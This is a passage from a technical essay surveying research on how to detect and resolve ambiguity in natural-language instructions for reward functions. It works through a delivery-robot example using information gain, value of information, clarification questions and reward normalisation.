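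*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applies a similar method to 64 requirements for a dialysis machine. A language model translated each requirement into formal logic five times, and a solver searched for situations where the translations conflicted. One requirement set a threshold for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and another set one for "200 to 400 mL/min", so it was unclear which applied at exactly 200. The solver found this case, which a reader could easily miss. After a round of clarification, all five translations of every requirement agreed, but that doesn't show that they match what the requirements' writers meant.

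For reward functions, the closest evidence comes from Eureka. Ma and colleagues normally scored a simulated humanoid on its forward speed. For one experiment, they had a person watch the trained agent after each round and comment in everyday language, and GPT-4 revised the reward based on those comments. One version walked with its torso very low, which the person called a "duck walk", and the next hopped on one foot. The person could name each fault on seeing it, and a later version ran upright.

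The researchers then showed 20 students who had no part in the research two videos in random order, one of this agent and one of the agent trained on Eureka's best reward for speed. A large majority preferred the agent shaped by the comments, which ran a little slower but more steadily. So people could recognise a preference that the speed metric left out.

The experiment supports showing people two behaviours. It is weaker evidence for sampling, because the steadier gait came from a person's comments, and nobody knows whether any of 16 independent rewards for running would have produced that gait. The students also hadn't set the task themselves, so their choices show what they like in a runner, not what they meant by an instruction.

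### When the samples agree and people would not

The main objection is that the samples reflect the habits of the language model that produced them. *Identifying & Interactively Refining Ambiguous User Goals for Data Visualization Code Generation* (2025) distinguishes the model's uncertainty, which the variety among sampled programs measures, from ambiguity, which depends on what the user wants. The samples can therefore agree even when users understand the request in different ways.

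*ClarEval* (2026) found this kind of failure in coding agents. When the agents had only one turn, their most common mistake was to adopt a likely assumption without mentioning it. For example, an agent told to "clean up" a data set would delete every row with a missing value. If an agent makes the same assumption in every sample, comparing the samples won't reveal it. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) cites work by Richter and Papadakis against the idea that samples will disagree when a requirement is ambiguous. When the samples agree, a system like ClarifyGPT doesn't ask a question.

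Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, measured how often sampling misses valid answers. They used questions for which annotators had recorded two or more valid answers. The questions in the Abg-CoQA data set are about a passage of text, and those in the Ambrosia data set are requests to search a database, such as "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may apply to both kinds of film or only to thrillers. The table shows the share of ambiguous questions for which a small language model, Qwen3 4B, produced every valid answer.

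| Method | Abg-CoQA (123 questions) | Ambrosia (131 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 10.6% | 0% |
| Five separate samples | 17.9% | 0% |
| Ten separate samples | 18.7% | 0% |
| Prompt to list up to five readings, with answers | 45.5% | 3.8% |
| Same, after training on ambiguous questions | 61.0% | 74.1% |

Doubling the number of samples from five to ten barely helped. On the database questions, the model kept repeating the same reading. Asking it to list the readings worked better, probably because the earlier ones were in its context and it could avoid repeating them.

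A larger model did not solve the problem. When Saparina and Lapata asked GPT-5.4 to list the readings of the Ambrosia questions, it found all of them only 16% of the time, even at its highest reasoning effort. The small trained model's lead comes partly from practice on similar questions. On a different set of database questions, the small model found every reading 49.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for a much larger untrained model from the same family.

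These results count against sampling, but they may not apply directly to rewards. Saparina and Lapata sampled only from the small model, at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely answers. Reward functions also contain numbers, which tend to vary between samples. Weights as close as 14 and 16 send the delivery robot along different routes, so sampling could easily reveal that the sender's trade-off between time and disturbance is unclear. It would be much less likely to reveal a concern that every candidate leaves out, such as noise.

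### When the samples disagree and nobody cares

A detector can also flag too much. Under ClarifyGPT's rule, one odd program among 16 is enough to flag a requirement as ambiguous. Forcing the candidates to disagree makes this worse, because it favours odd readings like the one about blue carpets.

Asking a language model directly doesn't avoid false alarms either. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) tested whether models could tell ambiguous programming requirements from clear ones. Some models caught over 96% of the ambiguous ones, but only about half of the requirements they flagged were ambiguous. If half the requirements in a test are ambiguous, a model could match that precision by flagging everything.

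Saparina and Lapata's training results show the trade-off between misses and false alarms. They trained their model on three ambiguous questions for every clear one. When they removed this balance and clear questions dominated, the share of its answers to clear questions on Abg-CoQA that were wrong or unnecessary fell from 59% to 18%. But the share of ambiguous questions for which it found every answer also fell, from 61% to 16%.

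A false alarm usually takes up a few minutes of somebody's attention, while a miss can put a robot on the wrong route for months. That favours a sensitive detector, as long as the reward designer removes errors and noise before showing anything to the sender, because a sender who has seen many pointless pairs of videos may stop looking carefully.

Questions can cause false alarms. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) built 500 planning problems in which a robot knew only some of a person's goals. The tasks were stacking blocks, making sandwiches, delivering packages, and operating planetary rovers and satellites. Each language model was given the goals the robot knew and the plan the person expected the robot to follow, and had to name all the person's goals. The plan was an imperfect clue because it relied on the person's mistaken beliefs about the starting situation.

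None of the models asked a question unless told to. In a second experiment, the researchers told them to ask questions first, and another language model that knew the true goals answered in place of a person. The table averages the published results for the five kinds of problem, with the same wording for the final request in both experiments.

| | Gemma-4-26B, no questions | Gemma, after questions | Qwen3.5-27B, no questions | Qwen, after questions |
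|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden goals found | 39% | 54% | 58% | 55% |
| Answers with every goal right and none added | 18% | 24% | 29% | 24% |
| Answers with invented goals | 17% | 33% | 11% | 37% |

Asking questions helped Gemma find more of the hidden goals, especially with the blocks, where the share it found rose from 33% to 66%. It didn't help Qwen. Both models invented goals much more often after asking questions, perhaps because asking about a possible goal made it seem more likely to be real.

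Some of this is due to the simulated person, which sometimes listed the goals outright, making the task too easy, and at other times gave false information. The researchers also chose the hidden goals at random, whereas people tend to leave out what they think is obvious. So the experiment is a better test of whether models can use answers to questions than of whether they can guess what real people leave unsaid. It still suggests that a designer should count the goals a model invents as well as those it finds, because Gemma's questions look like a clear success from the first row alone.

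### Preferences that form when people see the options

The argument so far has assumed that the sender already has an intention. Someone who has never shared a corridor with a robot may not have one yet. In *DISCOVERLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in writing and drawing tasks, using simulated users whose wishes start out broad and become specific only when a language model raises the right possibility. A user might start by wanting a poem with an animal in it, realise on reading a draft about a dog that the animal should be a pet, and only later settle on a cat.

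Kim and colleagues told two language models to help these users discover what they wanted. Llama 3.1 mostly asked questions, which the users couldn't answer, and its discovery score on drawing tasks fell from 45.6 to 40.0. Qwen3 offered concrete options instead, and its score on creative writing rose from 35.2 to 39.0. These results fit the case for showing people behaviours, but the researchers had built the users to be unable to describe a wish they hadn't yet discovered, which made broad questions likely to do badly.

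The study also included 75 real people, who each wrote a story, poem or essay with one of three models. Of those who used a model trained to help people discover their wishes, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the ordinary model and 72% for the ordinary model plus instructions. If the groups were equal in size, the gap between the first two is one person. Participants also spent less time with the trained model, but some found its options overwhelming. Some also found them "a bit standardised", which is the same lack of variety that limits sampled rewards.

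Someone reversed a preference in only four of the 75 conversations. That is mildly reassuring for a designer who relies on people's choices between behaviours, but these were single sessions, so they can't show whether people would choose the same way the following week.

Seeing the options may also create the preference. Kim and colleagues assume that users discover wishes they were already inclined towards, but acknowledge that in practice people may construct their wishes from whatever the model produces. A sender who watches the robot squeeze past a colleague may start to care strongly about disturbance, and might care less after also watching the 150-second trip. The designer should therefore show all the routes and their drawbacks before recording a preference.

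Apparent indecision can also be a sign that the candidate reward functions are wrong. A sender who prefers both A and C to B seems confused if every candidate adds a penalty for each person disturbed. But both choices fit a reward with a single, large enough penalty for disturbing anyone, however many people are disturbed. The sender may have had a clear view, and the designer may have been using the wrong form of reward.

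### Evidence from what the person does

An instruction and a demonstration can each help to explain the other. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Masked IRL* with a robot arm that carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The instruction "Stay away" leaves out what to stay away from. A demonstration that curves around the laptop might mean that the laptop matters, or just that the demonstrator likes wide curves. Together, the instruction and the demonstration suggest that the arm should stay away from the laptop.

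The researchers gave GPT-5 the instruction, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points, then asked it what would explain the difference between the paths. They tested six simulated preferences, such as staying close to the table, and left either the object or the relation to it out of the instruction. GPT-5's suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time.

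GPT-4o then picked out which of the 19 numbers describing the scene mattered for each instruction. Of the numbers it picked, 53% were relevant with the ambiguous instructions and 71% with GPT-5's clarified versions. It found about the same share of all the relevant numbers in both cases, 91% and 88%, so the demonstrations mainly helped it avoid picking irrelevant ones.

GPT-5 could suggest more than one reading, but it averaged only 1.12 per instruction. If it never gave more than two, then in at least about half of its failures it offered only one, wrong reading, and a designer looking for disagreement would have seen none. The test was also fairly easy, since only one preference applied at a time. In a later test on a real robot arm, two experts gave the demonstrations, but they followed preferences the researchers had assigned.

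The delivery designer could use the same method by watching how the sender carries parcels. If the sender walks route B instead of route A, the shortest path, a penalty per person can explain the choice, but a single penalty for disturbing anyone can't. If the sender walks route C, either penalty could explain it. This evidence doesn't depend on what a language model tends to write, but people may accept a delay for a robot that they wouldn't accept for themselves.

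### An experiment with real intentions

No study seems to have sampled reward functions for one task statement and checked the resulting differences in behaviour against what real people meant. Two papers come fairly close. *VIRAL* (2025) collected 1,777 human ratings of videos of agents trained on generated rewards, but the raters judged the videos against goals the researchers had written. *ROOT* (2026) searches through many reward programs for each requested behaviour, and human evaluators preferred its trained policies to those of earlier systems. This result shows that the search finds good policies, but it doesn't show whether differences among the rejected programs matched differences in what people wanted.

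An experiment with the delivery robot could test this directly:

1. Give the same sentence to 20 people who work in the building. Before anyone samples a reward, have each person choose privately how the robot should behave in a range of situations. The situations should come from watching the building for a week, because a language model might leave out the same things as the rewards it writes.
2. Repeat some of the situations a week later, and count a difference between people as real only if they stick to their choices. Record the unstable answers separately as undecided.
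3. Have a second team, which hasn't seen any answers, sample candidates, remove duplicates, train agents with several seeds and list the differences that remain after the tests for errors, poor learning and noise.
4. Show the 20 people each difference on that list and ask whether it matters to them. Mix in some trivial pairs to find out how often people say yes to anything.

Two numbers would then summarise how well the sample worked:

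$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{real differences between people that the sample flags}}{\text{all real differences between people}}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{flagged differences that matter to somebody}}{\text{all flagged differences}}$$

Suppose the 20 people differ on ten points and the sample flags 12 differences. Six of these match points on which people differ. Two more matter to everyone in the same way, for instance because nobody wants the robot to enter a meeting room. The other four matter to nobody. Recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%, and precision is 8 out of 12, or 67%.

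One task statement would not be enough to estimate recall precisely. If the method finds six of ten differences, the 95% interval for its recall runs from about 31% to 83%. Ten statements with ten differences each would narrow the interval to about 50% to 69% at the same recall, or somewhat wider if the method does much better on some statements than on others.

The experiment also needs baselines for sampling. A language model could list the ambiguities in the sentence, and a colleague could spend an hour doing the same. If either list has recall and precision similar to sampling's, there is little reason to train dozens of agents. The researchers should also repeat the sampling with more candidates and with different language models. If recall stops rising at 60% however many candidates they add, the missing 40% probably consists of assumptions all the models share.

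A version without volunteers would start with a detailed instruction and delete parts of it. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* describes ClarifyCodeBench, a programming benchmark built this way, which has 419 tasks with about 690 known gaps. A designer could write a full page about the delivery robot, cut it down to one sentence and count how many of the deleted points the sampled rewards disagree about. This can only test for gaps that the designer had already thought of.

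## Choosing the question that separates the candidates

After a designer has ruled out errors, poor learning and noise, only the sender can settle the remaining differences. Most people will answer a few questions about a delivery robot but not fifty, so it matters which come first. A designer can rank questions by information gain, meaning how much an answer would narrow down the candidates, or by value of information, meaning how much it would improve what the robot does. The two rankings can conflict, even in the small delivery example.

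### Two ways to score a question

Suppose 40% of the sampled rewards have a weight of 5 and favour route A, 40% have a weight of 20 and favour B, and 20% have a weight of 100 and favour C. A designer who treats these shares as probabilities can measure the uncertainty as entropy:

$$H(b) = -\sum_i b_i \log_2 b_i$$

Here $b_i$ is the probability of candidate i. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin, and the three candidates have an entropy of 1.52 bits. The expected information gain of a question q is the average drop in entropy over its possible answers a:

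$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(b) - \sum_a P(a \mid q)\, H(b_{q,a})$$

where $b_{q,a}$ is the set of probabilities after answer a. If each candidate implies a definite answer, the gain equals the entropy of the answers themselves. The best yes-or-no question is then one that splits the candidates in half.

The designer might ask whether passing two fewer people is worth 30 more seconds, which is the choice between A and B. Only a sender with a weight of 5 would say no, so the question splits the candidates 40 to 60 and yields 0.97 bits of information. The designer could instead ask whether avoiding the last person is worth another 60 seconds, which is the choice between B and C. That question splits the candidates 80 to 20 and yields 0.72 bits. The designer needs 1.6 questions on average to identify the weight when starting with the first question, and 1.8 when starting with the second.

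But the robot needs a route, not a weight. Let $\rho(r,i)$ be the regret of route r if candidate i is right. The value of information is the amount by which an answer is expected to lower the regret of the best available choice:

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \min_r \sum_i b_i\,\rho(r,i) \;-\; \sum_a P(a\mid q)\,\min_r \sum_i b_{q,a,i}\,\rho(r,i)$$

With regrets divided by their range, as in the earlier regret table, the robot's best choice before asking is route B, which has an expected regret of 0.4 × 20/75 + 0.2 × 40/210, or 0.145. If the robot asks the first question and the sender answers A, the weight must be 5 and no regret remains. If the sender answers B, the robot stays on route B, with a one-in-three chance that the weight is 100. The expected regret averaged over both answers is 0.038. If the robot asks the second question instead, an answer of C also leaves no regret. An answer of B leaves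 weights of 5 and 20 equally likely, and the robot then does slightly better on route A. The average expected regret for this question is 0.100.

The designer can also leave the regret undivided and read it in seconds.

| Question | Information gain | Expected regret afterwards, divided by range | Expected regret afterwards, in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.145 | 16 |
| A or B? | 0.97 bits | 0.038 | 8 |
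| B or C? | 0.72 bits | 0.100 | 4 |

The second question is better when losses are measured in seconds. It rules out the mistake of passing someone whom the sender would have waited a long time to avoid, and the robot can then lose at most 10 seconds, compared with 40 after the first question. Dividing by the range hides this difference, because 40 seconds looks small beside the 210 that could be lost with a weight of 100. When the candidates share a unit, as they do here, I would compare losses in that unit. The second question then saves 12 seconds per delivery on average, so if it takes up a minute of the sender's time, five such deliveries save that much time.

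A question that only separates equivalent rewards does not reduce expected regret. Suppose half of the candidates with a weight of 20 are the doubled copy that adds 300 points on delivery. Asking whether the formula should include those points yields 0.72 bits, as much as asking about B and C. But the robot takes route B whatever the answer, so the expected regret stays at 0.145. A designer who ranks questions by information gain therefore needs to remove duplicate rewards first.

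The value of information is never negative on average. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves this by extending a result from the 1960s. For any fixed action, the expected reward averaged over the possible answers is the same as it was before asking, so choosing the best action for each answer cannot lower it. The proof assumes that the assistant updates its beliefs correctly and has the same options before and after asking. Real models may not update correctly, as with the language models that invented more goals after asking questions about them. The paper also shows that information gain is a special case of the value of information, in which the assistant is rewarded only for being sure what the user wants.

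### Finding a question that divides the sample

With three candidates, a designer can write the questions by hand. For larger samples, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, have a language model do it:

1. Sample a set of solutions that all fit the request.
2. Sample several possible questions.
3. Work out how each solution would answer each question.
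4. Score each question by the entropy of those answers, minus the cost of asking.
5. Ask the question with the highest score.
6. Add the answer to the request and start again.

For rewards, the third step is a calculation, because each candidate's returns already show which of two trips it ranks higher.

Kobalczyk and colleagues tested the method on a guessing game with 15 animals. The guessing model listed 20 animals that fitted the answers so far, then considered five yes-or-no questions. It reached the right animal sooner when information gain determined which question to ask than when the model chose among the five itself or wrote a single question. The advantage was much smaller with GPT-4o-mini than with the weaker GPT-3.5. Both models are now old, so a current one might pick good questions without calculating information gain.

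The method did significantly worse when it weighted the animals by the model's own probabilities than when it counted them equally. This is a reason to distrust the shares of 40%, 40% and 20%, which reflect how the source tends to write rewards. With equal weights, the two delivery questions tie at 0.92 bits each.

Variety in the sample also mattered. Kobalczyk and colleagues estimated how informative 330 questions were, using different sets of animals. Ten animals from a prompt that asked for a "diverse" set gave an average score of 0.57, about the same as 30 animals from an ordinary prompt (0.58).

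In a second experiment, the task was to write a computer program, and each question was a test case. After four answers, programs written using answers to the chosen questions passed more hidden tests than those written using answers to unselected ones. Asking for the correct output for a given input gave the model more information than asking whether a stated output was correct. But a reference program gave all the answers, so they were never wrong, and the experiment couldn't show how many questions a person would tolerate.

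Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, apply a similar test to rewards learned by neural networks. They keep 16 reward networks that fit the answers so far, then look for pairs of short robot movements that the networks rank differently. If $n_+$ of the M networks prefer the first movement and $n_-$ prefer the second, the disagreement score is

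$$\frac{4\,n_+\,n_-}{M^2}$$

The score is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the networks agree. Xie and colleagues show a pair to the person only if it scores above 0.75, which requires at least five of the 16 networks to disagree with the rest. For the delivery, the choice between A and B scores 0.96 and the choice between B and C scores 0.64. The filter would therefore reject the choice between B and C, even though asking about it saves the most time, because the score depends on how many candidates disagree and not on how much time a wrong choice would lose.

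### When a question is worth asking

Kobalczyk and colleagues do not say when to stop asking. One simple rule is to keep asking until the uncertainty falls below a set level, but the robot's best route may be clear long before that. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a system called REVOIR that asks a question only if the expected improvement exceeds a penalty for asking. In its question-answering test, REVOIR holds five guesses about what the user means and considers five questions. For each question, it simulates the answer a user would give under each guess, updates the guesses and estimates how good its final response would be. It then subtracts a penalty for the words the user has to read and write, and compares the result with its estimate for responding straight away.

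One experiment compared REVOIR with a version that maximises information gain, using ambiguous questions and a simulated user. With a small language model and the largest word allowance, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions per conversation and its answers scored 0.55 out of 1. The information-gain version asked 9.1 questions and scored 0.54, because it kept asking until little uncertainty remained, whether or not that improved the answer.

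But REVOIR barely outperformed ordinary prompting on the same small model. REVOIR scored 0.544 with about four questions, and the model scored 0.541 with 3.8 when it was just told to reason and then either ask or answer. REVOIR's lead was clearer with larger models, which asked very few questions without it and gave worse answers as a result. Setting one of them to reason for longer made it ask even fewer.

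In a household test, an agent cooked meals for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied about half of the preferences, roughly matching an agent that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions. Given other users' preferences as examples, it satisfied 56% to 59%, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions. Part of its lead over the agent that always asked therefore came from information about what people tend to want.

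The best time to ask also depends on whether the person can correct a mistake afterwards. When the simulated users could reject an answer and explain why, REVOIR was the only method that asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total. If the sender can tell the delivery robot to go another way next time, one wrong trip may be less trouble than a question, unless it interrupts a job interview.

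REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can stop asking too early. Suppose the robot should switch to a longer route only if the sender is in no hurry and somebody along the usual route is on the phone. If both conditions are unlikely, learning about just one of them would not change the route. REVOIR therefore assigns no value to either question, although asking both could be useful.

### Narrowing a range of weights

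A designer doesn't have to start from a handful of sampled weights. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, start with every possible set of weights and treat it as a region in space. Each comparison of two trips rules out the weights on one side of a flat boundary. Their method finds a boundary through the centre of the remaining region, so that either answer removes a large part of it, and then invents two trips that produce that boundary. With n reward terms, the number of comparisons is at most of order

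$$n \log \kappa, \qquad \kappa = \frac{nR}{\varepsilon}$$

where R is the size of the starting region and ε is the error the designer will accept. Each tenfold gain in precision therefore adds about the same number of questions. Shi and Knox rely on known results in optimisation for this limit, and they haven't tested the method on people.

For the delivery, suppose the weight is between 0 and 200. The first question is whether the sender would wait 100 seconds to avoid passing one person. If not, the next question is about 50 seconds, and so on. Eight answers determine the weight to within a second. If the true weight is 20, five answers show that route B is best.

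Two questions would be enough if the designer looked at the routes first and asked only about weights of 15 and 60, where the best route changes. The precise weight is still useful if the robot will later work in other buildings, where the best route will change at other weights. A drawback of invented trips is that there may be no corridor that adds 50 seconds and avoids exactly one person. Shi and Knox suggest rounding the numbers and making the trips more like familiar ones, so that they are easier to judge.

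### Changing the situation instead

A designer can also change the building instead of the question. If the sender watches the robots in some situation and picks the best route, the information gained depends on how many different routes the candidate reward functions produce there.

| Situation | w = 5 | w = 20 | w = 100 | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty building | A | A | A | 0 |
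| People present, A and B open | A | B | B | 0.97 bits |
| People present, B and C open | B | B | C | 0.72 bits |
| People present, all routes open | A | B | C | 1.52 bits |

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) searches for such situations automatically. The designer drafts a reward that works in the situations seen so far. The system uses Inverse Reward Design's model of the designer to infer which true rewards could explain that draft. It then proposes the new situation that should reveal the most about the true reward, and the designer revises the draft to suit that situation.

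He and Dragan tested their method on a simulated car moving into the left lane, with a reward made of six weighted terms. They compared it with choosing situations at random and with choosing the hardest ones, where other cars and traffic cones were closest. With simulated designers, their method found rewards with lower regret in unseen traffic. The hardest situations tended to be repetitive, and earlier draft rewards often handled them already. One revealing situation was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the draft reward led to a crash.

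Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution also designed rewards over four rounds. Their final rewards led the car to break the fewest driving rules when the method chose the situations. In some of the situations the experts rated as the clearest failures, the car broke none of the seven rules, for example when it narrowly missed another car. An automatic check for rule-breaking would not have caught these failures. The method's main drawback is the amount of planning, because the system has to work out the best behaviour for every sampled reward in every situation it considers. That would be very slow if each behaviour needed a full training run.

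*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) keeps the situation fixed and restricts the options instead. In its example, Alice is writing a reward for a program that buys flights. Her draft finds the best flight, which costs \$7, so she never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. The system then asks her to choose between two rewards that both miss the best flight. One leads to a \$6 overnight flight and the other to an \$8 daytime flight, so her choice reveals the missing penalty.

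The same method works for the delivery. A sender who always picks route B could have a weight of 20 or 40. If the designer offers only rewards with weights of 5 and 100, the sender has to choose between A and C. A preference for C shows that the weight is above 30, which matters when route B is closed.

Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers on flights and on a small navigation task. After as few as five choices, choosing from small sets of rewards led to better behaviour in new situations than choosing freely among all of them. The first answer was less informative with a small set, though, because a free choice finds the best behaviour straight away. The system calculates the behaviour for a pool of rewards in advance, so the designer doesn't have to wait between questions.

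### Words, pairs of videos and demonstrations

The sender can answer in words, choose between two videos or demonstrate a trip. Words can name a concern directly, but the sender has to imagine the trips. Comparing two videos takes less imagination, but a single choice gives at most one bit of information, and the trips may differ in ways the designer didn't intend. A demonstration contains much more detail, though some of it is accidental.

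*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses the accidental part of demonstrations to decide what to ask. People tend to control what they are attending to, so it varies little between demonstrations. If something varies a lot, they may have overlooked it or may not care about it. Suppose the sender's own trips never pass anyone but take anywhere from 150 to 300 seconds. The robot can't tell whether the sender is indifferent to time or was just concentrating on people. The system compares each feature's variation with that expected from careful and careless demonstrators, and uses a language model to drop irrelevant features. It then names the doubtful feature, for instance by saying it is uncertain about distance to the laptop, and requests more demonstrations.

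In a study with a real robot arm, 12 people gave extra demonstrations of carrying a mug. When the robot named the doubtful feature, the learned reward improved by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward got worse by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance, and by 0.016 when it only showed what it had learned so far. These changes are small, and the robot always named the right feature. It also gave that feature extra weight in its calculations, which it couldn't do in the other two conditions.

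*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, replaces the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The robot keeps what it learned from the first demonstrations about well-controlled features, but discards what it inferred about the neglected ones. It then chooses comparisons by information gain, which steers them towards the neglected features. In simulation, the learned rewards scored 13% higher than the standard method's after five comparisons, and 11% higher after ten. In a study with another 12 people, both this method and telling people which feature to attend to improved the learned reward. The researchers had assigned the preference that participants were matching, so the study didn't test whether the questions could uncover people's own preferences.

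People rated comparisons as much less physically demanding than moving the arm by hand, with averages of 3.8 and 31.7. Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations, but the ratings came from separate groups of 12 people, so that gap could easily be chance. Without physical demand, the two workloads were nearly equal, so a long series of videos may tire the sender about as much as a long series of trips.

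Telling people what to look at made the comparisons easier, but it can also change their answers. If the designer tells a sender with a weight of 20 to focus on the number of people passed, the sender may choose route C even though they would normally prefer B. A designer who reads that answer as the sender's overall preference will conclude that the weight is above 60. Merker and colleagues avoid this error by assuming that the answer reflects only the named feature. But then the answer shows only that the sender minds passing people, not how much delay they would accept to avoid it. In simulations with one neglected feature, guided comparisons helped at first, but the learned reward then got worse as the robot's estimate of the balance between features deteriorated. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing them personally.

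For the delivery, it seems safer to state both sides of the trade-off in every question, and to mention the 60 extra seconds as prominently as the benefit of avoiding the person.

### Wrong answers

People sometimes give answers that don't match what they want. If the sender answers wrongly 10% of the time, and the designer allows for that, the choice between A and B gives 0.51 bits of information instead of 0.97. The expected regret after the answer is 0.075 instead of 0.038.

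Many of these mistakes will do little harm. A sender with a weight of 16 may well pick A over B, but the robot would then lose only two seconds per trip. Mindermann and colleagues' measure of information gain also gives low scores to questions that the person would answer almost at random, because it subtracts the uncertainty that would remain about the answer even if the true reward were known.

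Mistakes do more damage when the designer discards every candidate that conflicts with an answer. Xie and colleagues prove that a single false answer then permanently removes the true reward. They instead collect answers in batches and keep any candidate that agrees with enough of them. If up to 20% of the answers may be wrong, a candidate has to match only eight out of ten.

They tested this with a program that answered from a known reward and gave some false answers at random. In a simulated walking task, planning with the true reward scored 473.

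| False answers | Standard method | Batches with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 444 | 459 |
| 10% | 421 | 441 |
| 20% | 402 | 447 |
| 30% | 277 | 417 |

The researchers set the tolerance to the actual error rate, which a designer wouldn't know. In another test with 20% false answers, allowing for 30% made little difference, but allowing for none made the results much worse. Guessing too high is therefore better than guessing too low, although each batch then rules out fewer candidates and the person has to answer more questions. Errors are also harder to handle when they aren't random. A leading question pushes many answers in the same direction, so false answers could outnumber true ones.

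Consistent answers under Shi and Knox's method aren't evidence that the answers are right. The method only asks questions to which either answer is still possible, so even a mistaken answer can't produce a contradiction. Suppose a sender with a weight of 20 says by mistake that they would wait 100 seconds to avoid one person. Every later question concerns weights between 100 and 200. The sender says no each time, so the estimate settles just above 100. A long run of identical answers that pushes the estimate against an earlier boundary is a sign that the designer should repeat the question that set that boundary.

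### When the right reward is missing

Most of these methods assume that the true reward is among the candidates. If it isn't, a good question can make the designer confident in the wrong one. Suppose the sender would put a flat penalty of 300 on disturbing anyone, however many people are disturbed. The returns are −360 for A, −390 for B and −150 for C, so the sender wants route C. The designer, whose candidates all count the people disturbed, asks the sender to choose between A and B. The sender truthfully picks A, since both routes disturb somebody and A is faster. Only the candidate with a weight of 5 fits that answer, so the entropy falls to zero and the robot takes route A, which is 210 points worse than C for this sender.

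Asking the designer to compare B and C would have exposed the problem, because no weight per person fits a preference for both A and C over B. But once only one candidate is left, every further question has an information gain of zero, so a designer who follows the formula will never ask about B and C. It is therefore worth including, as a check, a few questions for which all the remaining candidates imply the same answer.

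Some of the systems allow new candidates. REVOIR's language model proposes a fresh set of guesses after each answer, so it can find a meaning it missed at first. He and Dragan let the designer add a new term to the reward while looking at a new situation, and then recalculate what all the earlier drafts imply. For the delivery, the simplest version is to let the sender answer "neither" and say why. If the sender replies that both routes go past the meeting room, the designer learns something that a choice between A and B could not reveal.

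## Acting when several candidates remain

The sender will probably stop answering questions while several candidates still fit everything they have said, but the robot has to take a route anyway. Suppose weights of 5, 20 and 100 remain, nothing favours one over another, and all three routes are open and have people on them.

The simplest course is to pick one candidate and train on it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that most reward-learning methods do this in effect, because they return an arbitrary reward among those that fit the data. A designer who does the same can at least record the choice. For w = 20, the note might read "takes route B; loses 20 seconds a trip if the weight is 5, or 40 if it is 100". Without this note, whoever maintains the robot next year may assume that the sender asked for a weight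 of 20.

Other rules use all the candidates:

| Rule | A | B | C | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average return | −185 | −132 | −150 | B |
| Highest worst return | −360 | −190 | −150 | C |
| Smallest largest regret, in seconds | 210 | 40 | 75 | B |
| Smallest largest regret, divided by range | 1 | 0.27 | 1 | B |

The average return equals the return under the average weight of 41.7, so the robot acts as if the designer knew that this was the sender's weight. One high candidate can change the robot's route. For example, replacing 100 with 200 raises the average weight to 75, and the robot takes route C.

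Choosing the route with the best worst-case return leads to C because the w = 100 candidate uses the largest numbers. No route has a lower return under either of the other candidates, so they don't affect the choice. Regret compares each route with the best one under the same candidate, so a candidate can't dominate just because all its returns are low, but it can still dominate if its returns are far apart. Adding a candidate with w = 1,000 raises route B's largest regret to 940 seconds, and minimising the largest regret then leads to C. Dividing each candidate's regrets by the range of its returns reduces B's largest regret to 0.32, and the robot stays on B.

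### Why rewards have no common scale

These candidates all subtract one point per second, so a designer can compare their regrets in seconds. Rewards from different sources usually have no common unit. One may be a reward model's score, another the percentage of a rubric's criteria met, and a third a total from code with arbitrary constants. Multiplying a reward by ten doesn't change the best policy, so the designer can't tell from behaviour which scale is right.

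If the w = 5 reward had subtracted 10 points per second and 50 per person, the average return and the worst return would both favour route A. Adding 300 points on delivery to the w = 100 reward instead would not change which route the average return favours, but the worst return would favour B rather than C. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) describes the same problem for an agent that averages over ethical theories. If one theory's values are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", the second gets far too much weight.

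Philosophers have studied how to put such theories on one scale. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* compares methods for doing this by whether they give equally credible theories an "equal say" in decisions. Four of these methods work as follows when applied to rewards.

| Quantity made equal for all rewards | What this assumes | Rewards it favours |
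|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | The most that can be at stake is the same | Those that sort options into fine and unacceptable |
| Best minus average | Choosing well gains the same over choosing at random | Those with a few terrible options |
| Average minus worst | The worst choice loses the same compared with a random one | Those with a few excellent options |
| Variance | The options are equally spread out overall | None so clearly |

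The article illustrates the first row with Sophie, who gives 1% credence to an absolute ban on lying and 99% to a form of utilitarianism whose outcomes range from ten billion happy lives to ten billion lives of agony. Once the two theories' ranges are made equal, one lie counts as much as that entire range, so Sophie may not lie even to save her family from a murderer. The article tentatively recommends equal variance. However, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a blog post about the same line of work, reports that no method was clearly best.

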